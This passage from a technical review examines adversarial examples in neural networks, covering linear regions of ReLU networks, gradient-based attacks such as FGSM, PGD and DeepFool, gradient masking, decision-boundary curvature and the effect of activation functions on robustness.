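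This is better evidence against the linear explanation than the number of pieces, but a large difference between gradients can come from a change in length alone. If the gradient grew to 3.5 times its length without turning, the difference would be 250% and the FGSM step would still point in the best direction. The difference also depends on which function's gradient is measured. In the two-unit network, the FGSM step from (2, 1) with ε = 0.6 stays inside one linear region, yet the gradient of the logistic loss along it differs from its starting value by 175% on average. An average over images also gives great weight to those with a very small starting gradient, because even a moderate change is then a large percentage.

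Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore refuted the linear explanation in the region sense for the networks they tested. Their gradient measurement makes a nearly constant gradient unlikely, but it doesn't separate changes in direction from changes in length, so it doesn't show how well a single step predicts the direction of the attack. The number of linear pieces can't be used to judge this either, because in the random two-layer networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, a step could cross more than a thousand region boundaries while the gradient changed by only 11%.

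In the same experiments, robustly trained networks unexpectedly had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. The reduction was greater for DiffAI than for PGD training. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or some other factor causes both. For DiffAI, the training method probably accounts for part of the reduction. Its bounds become looser when units can switch inside the ball, so minimising the loss on those bounds discourages switching.

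### Are regions larger near the data?

Studies disagree on whether the boundaries of linear regions are sparser near training images than elsewhere. Novak and colleagues reported in 2018 that trained networks have smaller gradients near the training data, and that these boundaries were less dense around training images after training. But Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, found more regions around training images than around random ones.

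Zhu and colleagues computed an upper bound on the number of linear regions in a ball of radius r around an image. For each unit, their algorithm uses the bounds from the previous layer to bound how far the pre-activation can move when the input moves by up to r. If the pre-activation cannot reach zero, the unit cannot switch on or off anywhere in the ball. If C units might switch, the ball intersects at most 2^C regions, so it lies in a single region when C is zero.

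The bound can be far too high when C is large. Ten parallel boundaries cut a ball into 11 regions, but the bound would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Some of the C units may also not switch in the ball, because errors in the layer-by-layer bounds accumulate. Zhu and colleagues therefore also counted the images for which C was zero.

They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to tell the digit 0 from the digit 4, after shrinking the MNIST images to 6 × 6 pixels. The radius was 0.4. During the first few of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the number of regions around the images fell and the boundaries moved away. After that, the number rose and the boundaries moved closer. The paper's abstract mentions only that boundaries tend to move away from training points, which they did only early in training.

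This pattern may reconcile the two findings, because the number of boundaries near the data can change during training. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is also weak evidence about the number of regions around photographs, since its inputs had only 36 values and it computed a bound rather than a count.

Daroczy notes an earlier finding that the total number of regions hardly changes during training in realistic cases, and suggests that learning may instead redistribute the regions over the input space. If so, the changes that matter for robustness would not show up in a count over the whole space, and detecting them would require measurements close to the data.

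### How boundaries move during long training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk followed the boundaries for much longer. They used a measure called local complexity, which *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes. It places two points along each of P perpendicular directions, at a distance r on either side of x. The network processes all 2P points, and the measure counts the units across all layers whose pre-activation is positive at some of the points and negative at others.

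Local complexity thus counts boundaries rather than regions, and it greatly underestimates the number of boundaries inside a ball of radius r. With P = 12, the usual setting, only 24 points represent a neighbourhood that may have thousands of dimensions. If the directions are random, a first-layer boundary in MNIST's 784 dimensions typically has to pass within about 0.07r of the ball's centre to separate any of the points. The value is still useful for comparing stages of training.

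Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity near the data falls, rises, then falls again. During the second fall, long after accuracy on clean test images has levelled off, the networks become more robust to PGD. They call this "delayed robustness" and the accompanying movement of boundaries away from the data "region migration". They observed it in fully connected and convolutional networks on images and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Zhu and colleagues' networks showed the same initial fall and rise, but their 20 epochs of training may have been too few to reach the second fall.

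The linear-region boundaries that move away from the data accumulate around the decision boundary, and the function becomes almost constant around each training image. This supports the simpler explanation for Sotoudeh and Thakur's FGSM ratios, at least for networks trained long enough. Gradient masking also becomes a serious concern, because an almost constant function has almost no gradient. PGD can then fail even when adversarial examples exist nearby, as it does from (−2, 1) in the two-unit network.

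Fahradyan and colleagues addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of them, Square, uses no gradients, so it is a useful check on the image networks. Robustness still increased as the boundaries moved away. However, they used 10 steps per gradient attack and 2,000 queries for Square, while the standard version of AutoAttack uses 100 steps and 5,000 queries. The test therefore reduces the concern about masking but doesn't remove it.

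### Does low local complexity imply robustness?

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give local complexity a different definition that is easier to analyse. They add small normally distributed noise to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly, and compute the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume at x. They then average this density over the data. It is approximately

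LC ≈ sum over units of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))

where zᵢ is the unit's weighted sum before the bias, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold that zᵢ must exceed. The average includes only inputs at which the unit can influence the output through later units that are on. A unit adds most when its weighted sum is close to its threshold and changes quickly with the input.

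They prove that local complexity limits the average length of the output's gradient over the data, which they call total variation. Up to correction terms, the bound has the form

total variation ≤ constant × (largest Cₗ) × LC

where Cₗ is the steepest slope of the part of the network after layer l. The factor Cₗ is essential. Multiplying the output weights by ten makes the gradient ten times as long but leaves every boundary where it was, so the number of boundaries cannot limit steepness by itself.

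For a network with a single input value, Patel and Montúfar also prove that a low enough total variation rules out adversarial examples around a confidently classified point. Any path from the point to an adversarial example must pass through every value in between, so the slopes along the way must add up to the margin. The data must also have some minimum density throughout the interval, because a steep stretch with little data would barely affect the average slope. With thousands of input values, an attacker can choose from many paths, and the average gradient over the data gives little information about the steepest one.

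Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer to classify 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and total variation both fell as robustness rose. But total variation and the slopes Cₗ can change together in complicated ways, and Patel and Montúfar caution that their theorem may not fully explain how total variation relates to local complexity during training.

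The role of weight decay is also unclear. Patel and Montúfar prove that networks with small weights have low local complexity, and they measured lower values with stronger weight decay. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay delays the characteristic rise and fall. These results are compatible, since weight decay could delay the rise and fall and still lower the final value.

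A network can also have few linear regions because it failed to learn. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compared networks trained on labelled images with self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled ones. A self-supervised network might learn, for example, to give two altered versions of an image similar internal representations. The study counted the exact regions on a flat slice through three images from different classes.

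| Training method | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Regions, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, with labels | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SimCLR, self-supervised | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| SimSiam, self-supervised | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

FashionMNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing. The networks on each dataset shared the same encoder architecture, so the training method alone can change the number of regions almost tenfold. But the self-supervised networks were less accurate, and Muthivhi and van Zyl did not measure robustness.

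They also removed a component of SimSiam that prevents it from giving every image the same representation, a failure known as collapse. After about 150 training steps, only around 5% of the original regions remained. The usual warning sign, a fall in the variation among representations, appeared only at about step 400. A fully collapsed network would have large regions and resist every attack because its output never changes, but it would be useless as a classifier.

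### What pushes the boundaries away?

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations cause region migration. Massive activations are a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first studied them in large language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image networks, including a ResNet18 and a fully connected network with residual connections. Residual connections carry each layer's input forward unchanged alongside its output, so a large value can persist through many layers.

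A unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off at a boundary whose distance from the layer's input x is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Suppose x has 200 entries of about 1, and w has length 1, so its entries are typically about 0.07 in size. The weighted sum is then typically about 1 in size, and so is the distance. If one entry of x grows to 100, it contributes about 7 to the sum, and the distance becomes several times larger.

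In a residual ReLU network, a large enough activation provably keeps a whole ball of inputs away from every boundary between linear regions. The theorem assumes that every unit in every layer weights that activation heavily enough that the other entries cannot cancel its effect. The activation required for a ball of a given size also grows exponentially with depth, because a perturbation may grow at each layer.

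To test the proposed cause, they set the largest activations in three trained networks to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen activations. Consistency is the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack leaves unchanged.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny, images | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
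| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M, varied text | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations brought boundaries closer in all three networks, which supports the claim that these activations help keep boundaries away. The result is weaker evidence that distant boundaries cause robustness, because the removal also reduced ordinary accuracy, most of all in the GPT network. A damaged network may change its predictions easily for other reasons. Setting random activations to zero is a mild control because most of them are small. A better control would reduce accuracy as much as removing the largest activations does, without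 moving the boundaries.

### Region sizes and usual perturbations

The neighbourhoods used to measure local complexity are much smaller than the perturbation balls used to measure robustness. The table compares them for three of Fahradyan and colleagues' image networks, assuming that ε limits the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Under that assumption, the longest perturbation has Euclidean length ε√n.

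| Network | Local complexity radius r | Attack ε | Longest perturbation | Ratio to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, MNIST | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 168 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 139 |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 28 |

An attacker can therefore move far beyond the area in which the measure detected fewer boundaries. The attacks were also weak. The ε of 0.0025 used for CIFAR-10 is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale and about a twelfth of the usual 8/255. Delayed robustness to perturbations this small doesn't imply robustness at 8/255.

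Sotoudeh and Thakur's lines from black images give a rough estimate of how many linear pieces a small perturbation crosses in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the longest perturbation at ε = 8/255 has about 6% of the line's Euclidean length. If the pieces were evenly spread, a step of that length along the line would cross about 160 of them in the small network and 880 in the large one. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the pieces may be spread unevenly and darkening an image is different from attacking it. With a fifth as many pieces, the largest reduction that Sotoudeh and Thakur found in robustly trained networks, the step would still cross about 30 to 180.

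## How can a single gradient step succeed when it crosses many linear regions?

An attack succeeds if the score has changed enough by the end of the step. Suppose the step has Euclidean length r and direction u, a vector of length 1. Let ℓⱼ be the length of the path inside the j-th linear region it crosses, and gⱼ the gradient of the score f in that region. Then

f(x + ru) − f(x) = ℓ₁(g₁·u) + ℓ₂(g₂·u) + … = r × (average slope along the path)

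The slope gⱼ·u is the component of the gradient along the step. The rest of the gradient can change at every boundary without affecting the result. A one-step attack therefore works if the average slope stays close to the slope at x, even if the gradient as a whole changes a lot.

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values. Suppose we step along its gradient g, and the gradient in every other region is g plus a change 2.5 times as long as g, in a random direction chosen independently for each region. This matches the average difference of more than 250% that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured with ExactLine. Each of these gradients is about 2.7 times as long as g and points about 68° away from it. But a random vector of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions typically has a component of only 1/√3,072, or 1.8%, along any given direction, so the slope along g typically changes by only 2.5 × 1.8% = 4.5%.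 Averaging over 100 regions of equal length reduces this variation to 0.45%.

The random direction of the changes is an assumption that only measurements on trained networks can test. If the changes all pointed directly against g, the slope would be −1.5 times its original value, and the step would move the score the wrong way. The illustration also depends on the clean image's gradient being the part that all regions share. If that gradient had its own random part, 2.5 times as long as the shared part, the attacker would mostly follow the random part, and the score would change by only about 14% of the predicted amount.

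The score stays nearly straight across many regions if the upward and downward bends at their boundaries roughly cancel. At a boundary where one unit switches, let v be the gradient of that unit's pre-activation and c the rate at which the score changes with the unit's output. If the unit switches on along the step direction u, v·u is positive and the slope gains c(v·u). If it switches off, v·u is negative and the slope loses c(v·u). Either way, the slope changes by c|v·u|, so the score bends upwards when c is positive and downwards when c is negative. These bends roughly cancel in random networks, whose output weights have random signs, but training adjusts those weights and could upset the balance.

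### What curvature means in a piecewise linear network

The second derivatives of the class scores are zero inside a linear region and undefined on a boundary, where the gradient jumps. We therefore have to measure curvature by how much the slope changes over a finite step.

The result depends heavily on that length. In the two-unit network, start at (2, 1) and lower both coordinates by s. The output f falls at a rate of 4 until s = 1, where h₁ switches off, and then stays at −2. Dividing the change in slope by s gives:

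| Step s | Slope at the start | Slope at the end | Change in slope per unit of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A single boundary can therefore produce any value from 0 to almost 4. A measurement is informative about an attack only if its step is about as long as the attack's.

In the random two-layer networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, the gradient changes irregularly over very short distances but is nearly constant over the longer steps that flip the output. Over even longer distances, comparable to the length of the input vector, the function may be very complicated.

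The softmax loss adds curvature of its own. Let V be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores, and p the vector of predicted probabilities. Inside a linear region, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

Vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)V

Along a direction u, this gives the variance of the class scores' slopes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The variance is never negative, so the loss can only bend upwards inside a region. It is close to zero when the network gives one class nearly all the probability. This upward bend makes the tangent at (2, 1) in the two-unit network underestimate how fast the loss rises, but the tangent still gives the right direction for the attack.

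### How straight are the scores of trained networks?

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an attack that relies on linear approximations of the class scores. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Replace f with its tangent at the current input.
2. Move to the nearest point where the tangent is zero, which means adding −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² to x.
3. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.
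4. Lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, so that it crosses the decision boundary and doesn't stop on it.

With more than two classes, DeepFool applies the same approximation to the difference between the predicted class's score and each other class's score, then steps toward the nearest estimated boundary. At (2, 1) in the two-unit network, the first step is −0.2·(1, 3), which ends at (1.8, 0.4). There, f is exactly zero because the path stays inside one linear region.

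On trained image networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool needed fewer than three steps. A low step count doesn't show that the score is straight, because a score that becomes steeper along the way would also cross zero on the first step. But the step would then overshoot, and the perturbation would be longer than necessary. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly shorter than those from the slow optimiser Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. For one CIFAR-10 network, they averaged 2.3% of the image's length, compared with 2.4%. This suggests that the tangent is fairly accurate as far as the decision boundary.

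For ImageNet networks, however, the boundary is very close to the image. DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, while an attack with ε = 8/255 can move an image by about 6% of its length. DeepFool's results are therefore little evidence that these networks are close to linear over the larger distance.

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested the linearity of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG somewhat beyond the decision boundary, using ImageNet photographs. They removed the final softmax layer so it would not distort the result. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of the network's top five, then doubled it. They drew a straight line between the correct class's scores at the clean image and at the doubled perturbation,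 and measured how far the score at the original perturbation was from that line.

The error was orders of magnitude smaller than when Luo and colleagues assumed that the network was linear everywhere, meaning that f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ). This is a weak baseline, because even an exactly affine function violates that assumption unless f(0) is zero. The midpoint test is also easy to pass, since an S-shaped curve can cross the straight line at its midpoint. Still, the results favour approximate linearity near the image over linearity everywhere. For larger perturbations, the effect on the score stopped growing at the same rate, which Luo and colleagues attributed to more ReLUs switching off. The flat stretch beyond s = 1 in the two-unit network has the same cause.

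They also added only part of each perturbation to the image. The part covering the object reduced accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation, while the part covering the background reduced it much less, with a gap of about 40 percentage points for AlexNet. They concluded that networks are locally linear where they recognise an object and may be non-linear elsewhere. But a linear function with larger weights on the object would give the same result, so this experiment is better evidence of where the gradient is large than of where the network is linear.

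### Flat decision boundaries

Several studies measure the curvature of the decision boundary instead of the score. Let F be the difference between two class scores, H its matrix of second derivatives and v a direction that lies within the boundary. The curvature of the boundary along v is

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖²·‖∇F‖)

The curvature of the decision boundary describes how the boundary bends, not how the score changes as an attack crosses it. For example, the score f = w·x + (w·x)³ has a flat boundary, but the slope of f changes quickly along the attack. A flat boundary is therefore not enough to show that the gradient at the starting point accurately predicts the score after a single step.

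Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, examined points on the decision boundaries of two convolutional networks near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Many of the curved directions were the same across images. From 100 training images, they extracted 200 shared directions, and noise confined to these directions caused many more errors than noise perpendicular to them.

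They then projected adversarial perturbations onto the 200 directions. The projections were 0.64 and 0.60 times as long as the full perturbations for the two networks, compared with 0.25 for random noise. So 36% to 41% of an adversarial perturbation's squared length lay in 6.5% of the dimensions. Adversarial perturbations therefore lie disproportionately in directions in which the boundary bends, so it is risky to assume that bends are random relative to the attack.

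*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) adds that the class scores barely change along the flat directions, even over long distances, but change a lot along the curved ones. Much of the reported flatness therefore comes from directions that barely affect the scores, so it provides little support for the linear explanation, which requires the scores to change linearly along directions where they change quickly.

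Curvature also seems necessary to explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) derives an upper limit on the length of such a pattern, assuming the boundary is locally flat. This limit is too large to explain how vulnerable deep networks are, and the paper attributes the remaining vulnerability to curvature.

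These measurements raise a technical problem for ReLU networks, because H is zero almost everywhere. Fawzi and colleagues' paper does not explain how they computed H. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, replaced the ReLUs with ELUs, which are curved for negative inputs, and report that this hardly affected accuracy. Boundaries in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 curved more within the subspaces spanned by attack directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues left ReLU networks for future work, so it is still an assumption that these results apply to them.

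Paiton and colleagues also searched for up to 50 perpendicular attack directions around each image. With perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25, the normally trained network's accuracy fell from 95% to 2% along the closest direction and to 10% along the tenth. At length 0.5, it was zero along all ten. This supports the view that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than narrow pockets. However, they found that the perpendicular attacks Tramèr and colleagues counted on MNIST were no longer perpendicular after clipping to the valid pixel range, so those earlier counts may be inaccurate.

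### Many regions, little bending

The number of linear regions would still be useful if it tracked how far the score departs from a straight line. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* They connected two inputs with a path, drew a straight line between the scores at its ends and measured the area between that line and the actual score, which they call the absolute deviation.

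A simple calculation shows why the two measures can disagree. Let a score start and end at zero on a path of length 1, with a slope that is always either 2 or −2:

| Shape | Linear pieces | Largest height | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large tooth | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 small teeth | 200 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The slope changes by the same amount at every peak in both shapes. The second has 100 times as many pieces, yet stays 100 times closer to the straight line because each slope lasts for a much shorter distance. Small regions can therefore help a function stay nearly linear over a longer step.

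Gamba and colleagues compared the measures on 1,024 closed paths, each joining shifted copies of one training image. They trained VGG8 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG8 on CIFAR-100, with or without data augmentation, and randomised a share of the labels for some of the CIFAR-10 networks. Across all settings, the rank correlation between the number of regions and the absolute deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 means that both rank the paths in the same order.

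The measures also responded differently to training. As the share of random labels rose, the absolute deviation generally increased in both architectures, but the number of regions rose for ResNet18 and fell for VGG8. In another experiment, ResNet18 was trained at increasing widths with 20% of the labels random. The number of regions rose steadily with width. The deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit all the training labels, then fell along with the test error.

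Absolute deviation grows with the size of the scores, so some of the differences between networks may reflect scale instead of shape. This doesn't affect the weak correlations, which compare paths within a single network. The paths follow small shifts of an image, not attacks, so the results don't show how straight the score is along an adversarial direction. But they show that counting regions can't replace measuring that straightness directly.

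### How much do extra steps help?

If the score were straight, an attacker would gain little from recomputing the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM under an ℓ∞ limit. The table gives the perturbation as a fraction of the image's largest pixel value:

| Network | DeepFool, average over images | FGSM, enough for 90% error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
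| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

The comparison favours DeepFool because its figure is an average, which is usually smaller than the value needed for 90% of images, the figure given for FGSM. If a classifier were exactly linear and the images' distances from its boundary followed the positive half of a normal distribution, FGSM would be the best possible attack, but the ratio of its figure to DeepFool's would still be 2.1. Bending can therefore explain only a modest part of the difference in the table.

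On the ImageNet networks, FGSM needed perturbations 13 times as long for CaffeNet and 25 times as long for GoogLeNet, measured in Euclidean length. This measure puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it optimises for a different norm, but that would add only about 25% to the length if the gradient's entries were normally distributed. The rest of the difference could come from bending, from gradients concentrated in a few pixels, or from a minority of images that are much harder to attack.

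For some datasets, FGSM did not reach 100% error even with a very large ε. A perturbation ball of that size contains images of other classes, so it must contain misclassified inputs, but a single step based on the gradient at the clean image doesn't reach them.

### How a bent loss hides adversarial examples

A small bend in the wrong place can defeat a one-step attack completely. In the two-unit network, let s = x₁ + x₂ − 3, which is zero at (2, 1), and add two hidden units:

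f̃ = f − 5·[ReLU(s + 0.01) − ReLU(s − 0.01) − 0.01]

The expression in brackets equals s when s is between −0.01 and 0.01, and stays at −0.01 below that strip and 0.01 above it. The new units therefore change the output by at most 0.05. But inside the strip they change the gradient from (1, 3) to (−4, −2), which reverses both signs.

FGSM now increases both coordinates at (2, 1), which makes the network more confident in the correct answer. The adversarial example at (1.4, 0.4) still exists, with f̃ = −0.35, but the tangent at (2, 1) predicts 5.6 there. The average slope along the path to (1.4, 0.4) has barely changed, but FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point.

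PGD with steps of 0.2 also fails if it starts at the clean input, because it moves back and forth between (2, 1) and (2.2, 1.2). But from almost any random start in the ball of radius 0.6, six such steps lead to (1.4, 0.4). This gradient masking comes from a bend in the function, unlike the masking at (−2, 1), where the function is flat and the gradient is zero. The network is no harder to fool for an attacker who tries more than one starting point.

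The same problem can make a defence look better than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool after each pass through the data. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the improvement and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained to resist one-step attacks were still vulnerable to attacks with many steps. A large gap between the success of one-step and multi-step attacks is therefore a warning sign, though a small gap is less informative because masking can defeat both kinds of attack.

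### Steep or flat, straight or bent

The steepness and bending of a score together determine what we can infer about robustness from its gradient. In the table below, a score is steep if its tangent predicts a change of class somewhere in the perturbation ball, and flat if the predicted change in the score is much smaller than the margin. It is straight if its deviation from the tangent is small compared with the margin throughout the ball, and bent otherwise.

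| | Straight | Bent |
|---|---|---|
| **Steep** | Adversarial examples exist, apart from borderline cases, and one gradient step finds them. Example: (2, 1) with ε = 0.6. | Adversarial examples may exist, but one step can miss them. Example: (2, 1) with ε = 0.6 and the two added units. |
| **Flat** | No adversarial examples exist, because the score cannot change enough. Example: (−2, 1) with ε = 0.6. | Adversarial examples may exist where the gradient gives no hint of them. Example: (−2, 1) with ε = 1.5. |

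The same input can move from one cell to another as ε grows, as (−2, 1) does.

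## Do less linear activation functions make networks more robust?

If near-linear hidden units cause adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues argue, less linear units should make networks more robust. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes using less linear units as the natural response to their explanation. Researchers usually try this by changing the activation function, which a hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

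### Units that respond only near a centre

Goodfellow and colleagues made the first attempt themselves, with a shallow RBF network. In its simplest form, the network gives each class the probability

p = exp(−b‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is a centre and b is positive. The probability is highest at the centre and falls towards zero in every direction, whereas a linear score keeps growing in one direction.

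The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images under FGSM with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Softmax regression misclassified nearly every image under the same attack, with much higher confidence. On Gaussian noise, the RBF network gave no digit a probability above one half.

The formula explains why its confidence collapses. Adding a perturbation η with entries of ±ε changes the squared distance to a centre by

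2η·(x − μ) + ε²n

The second term is positive and the same for every centre. For an MNIST image it is 0.25² × 784 = 49, so a perturbation this large tends to push the image away from all ten centres. The first term depends on the signs in η, which an attacker could choose to move the image towards a wrong centre. FGSM is designed only to raise the loss, so an attack designed to produce confident mistakes might achieve a confidence above 1.2%.

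The RBF network was still wrong on more than half of the images, so its main advantage is that its low confidence could serve as a warning. It also generalises poorly, because its units do not tolerate much variation in how a digit looks. Goodfellow and colleagues could not train the deeper versions that might have fixed this.

### Higher powers in an associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, managed to train a strongly non-linear model on MNIST. An associative memory stores patterns and compares new inputs with them. Theirs has 2,000 patterns, each with 784 pixel weights and ten label weights, which it learns by gradient descent. To score a class, the model measures how well the image and that label together overlap with each pattern, applies the function

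Fₙ(t) = tⁿ if t ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

and adds up the results. It then subtracts the same sum computed with the label switched off.

*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a review of such models, explains that the model is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose activation function is roughly the derivative of Fₙ. For n = 2 this is a ReLU, up to a constant factor, and for n = 30 it is proportional to t²⁹.

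Suppose an image overlaps with one pattern by 1 and with another by 0.8. With n = 2, the second pattern contributes 64% as much as the first, so the model can combine many partial matches. With n = 30, it contributes 0.12% as much, so the best match determines the answer. As a result, training with small n produces features that several digits share, while training with large n produces patterns that mostly look like a typical example of one digit. Test error stays between 1.4% and 1.8% throughout.

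To attack the models, Krotov and Hopfield changed each image in small steps towards the model's second-ranked class until the predicted label changed. They set no limit on the size of the change, so the attack succeeded on nearly every image. The appearance of the altered images depended on n. With n = 2 or 3, they looked like the original digit with faint speckles, while with n = 30 they looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a ghostly second digit on top.

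This suggests that larger and more meaningful changes are needed to fool the n = 30 model, but Krotov and Hopfield judged the images by eye and reported no perturbation sizes. Following the gradient also may not lead to the nearest adversarial example, so a smaller change might have fooled the model.

They then tested transfer, and the n = 30 model correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the n = 2 and n = 3 models. However, these images lay only one small step past the decision boundary of the model they were made to fool, and Tramèr and colleagues' measurements suggest that an attacker should go somewhat further to fool a second model. Such images did transfer between the n = 2 and n = 3 models, so the n = 30 model does differ from them, but an attacker could target it directly instead of relying on transfer.

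Fooling Tanay and Griffin's well-regularised linear classifiers also required visible, digit-like changes. The benefit of large n may therefore come from the digit-like patterns the model learns, with the non-linear units mainly helping it learn them.

Another of Krotov and Hopfield's experiments fits this interpretation. They replaced the ReLUs in ordinary deep networks with higher powers and changed nothing else. These networks resisted attacks better than ReLU networks but worse than the associative memory, so they concluded that changing the activation function "is not enough". *Memory as an Energy Landscape* also warns against assuming that the robustness carries over to other networks with high powers.

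### Smooth replacements for ReLU

Later work mostly changed the activation function within adversarial training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that the problem with ReLU is its kink at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. They replaced it with smooth functions, meaning functions whose slope has no jumps. Two of them are

softplus: log(1 + exp(αt))/α

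SiLU: t/(1 + exp(−t))

"Smooth Adversarial Training" trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images perturbed by a single-step attack and tested it against 200 steps of PGD, both at ε = 4/255. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy on the attacked images from 33.0% to 42.3% and on clean images from 68.8% to 69.7%.

To find the cause, they kept ReLU in the network but used the slope of softplus, with α = 10, when computing gradients during training:

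| Gradient calculation that used softplus | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends, so they are exactly linear on each region. Better gradients alone added 3.9 percentage points, and also using softplus in the network brought the total gain to 5.7. Most of the gain from softplus therefore came from better training rather than from less linear units in the finished network.

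Smooth gradients help the attack because they include units that are about to switch on. If a unit's weighted sum is −0.1, the ReLU gradient through it is zero, even though a small step may switch it on. The softplus gradient is 0.27. A single-step attack using these gradients cut a normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 16.9% using the ReLU gradients. Training on stronger attacks makes the network more robust.

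Two further experiments support the focus on the kink. A function that is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but bends smoothly above zero reached 40.3%, so the gain doesn't depend on responding to negative inputs. Xie and colleagues also tested ELU, which equals t for positive inputs and α(eᵗ − 1) for negative ones. ELU is smooth only when α = 1, and raising α to 2 introduced a kink and lowered robustness by 7.9 points. A variant that stays smooth at α = 2 lowered it by only 0.5 points.

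An activation function can be smoother than ReLU without being less linear. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while that of SiLU rises only from about 0.45 to 0.55, so SiLU is much closer to a straight line over this range. Between −5 and 5, both slopes change by about 1. Replacing ReLU with SiLU spreads the same change in slope over a longer distance, so SiLU's success is not evidence that linear units make networks less robust.

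The gain is also less consistent on other data. With AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that softplus improved robust accuracy over ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, by 0.7. SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU and also had higher training error.

### Low curvature and overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy often keeps rising on the training images after it has started to fall on test images. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that this overfitting depends on the activation function's curvature, which they measured by its largest second derivative. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

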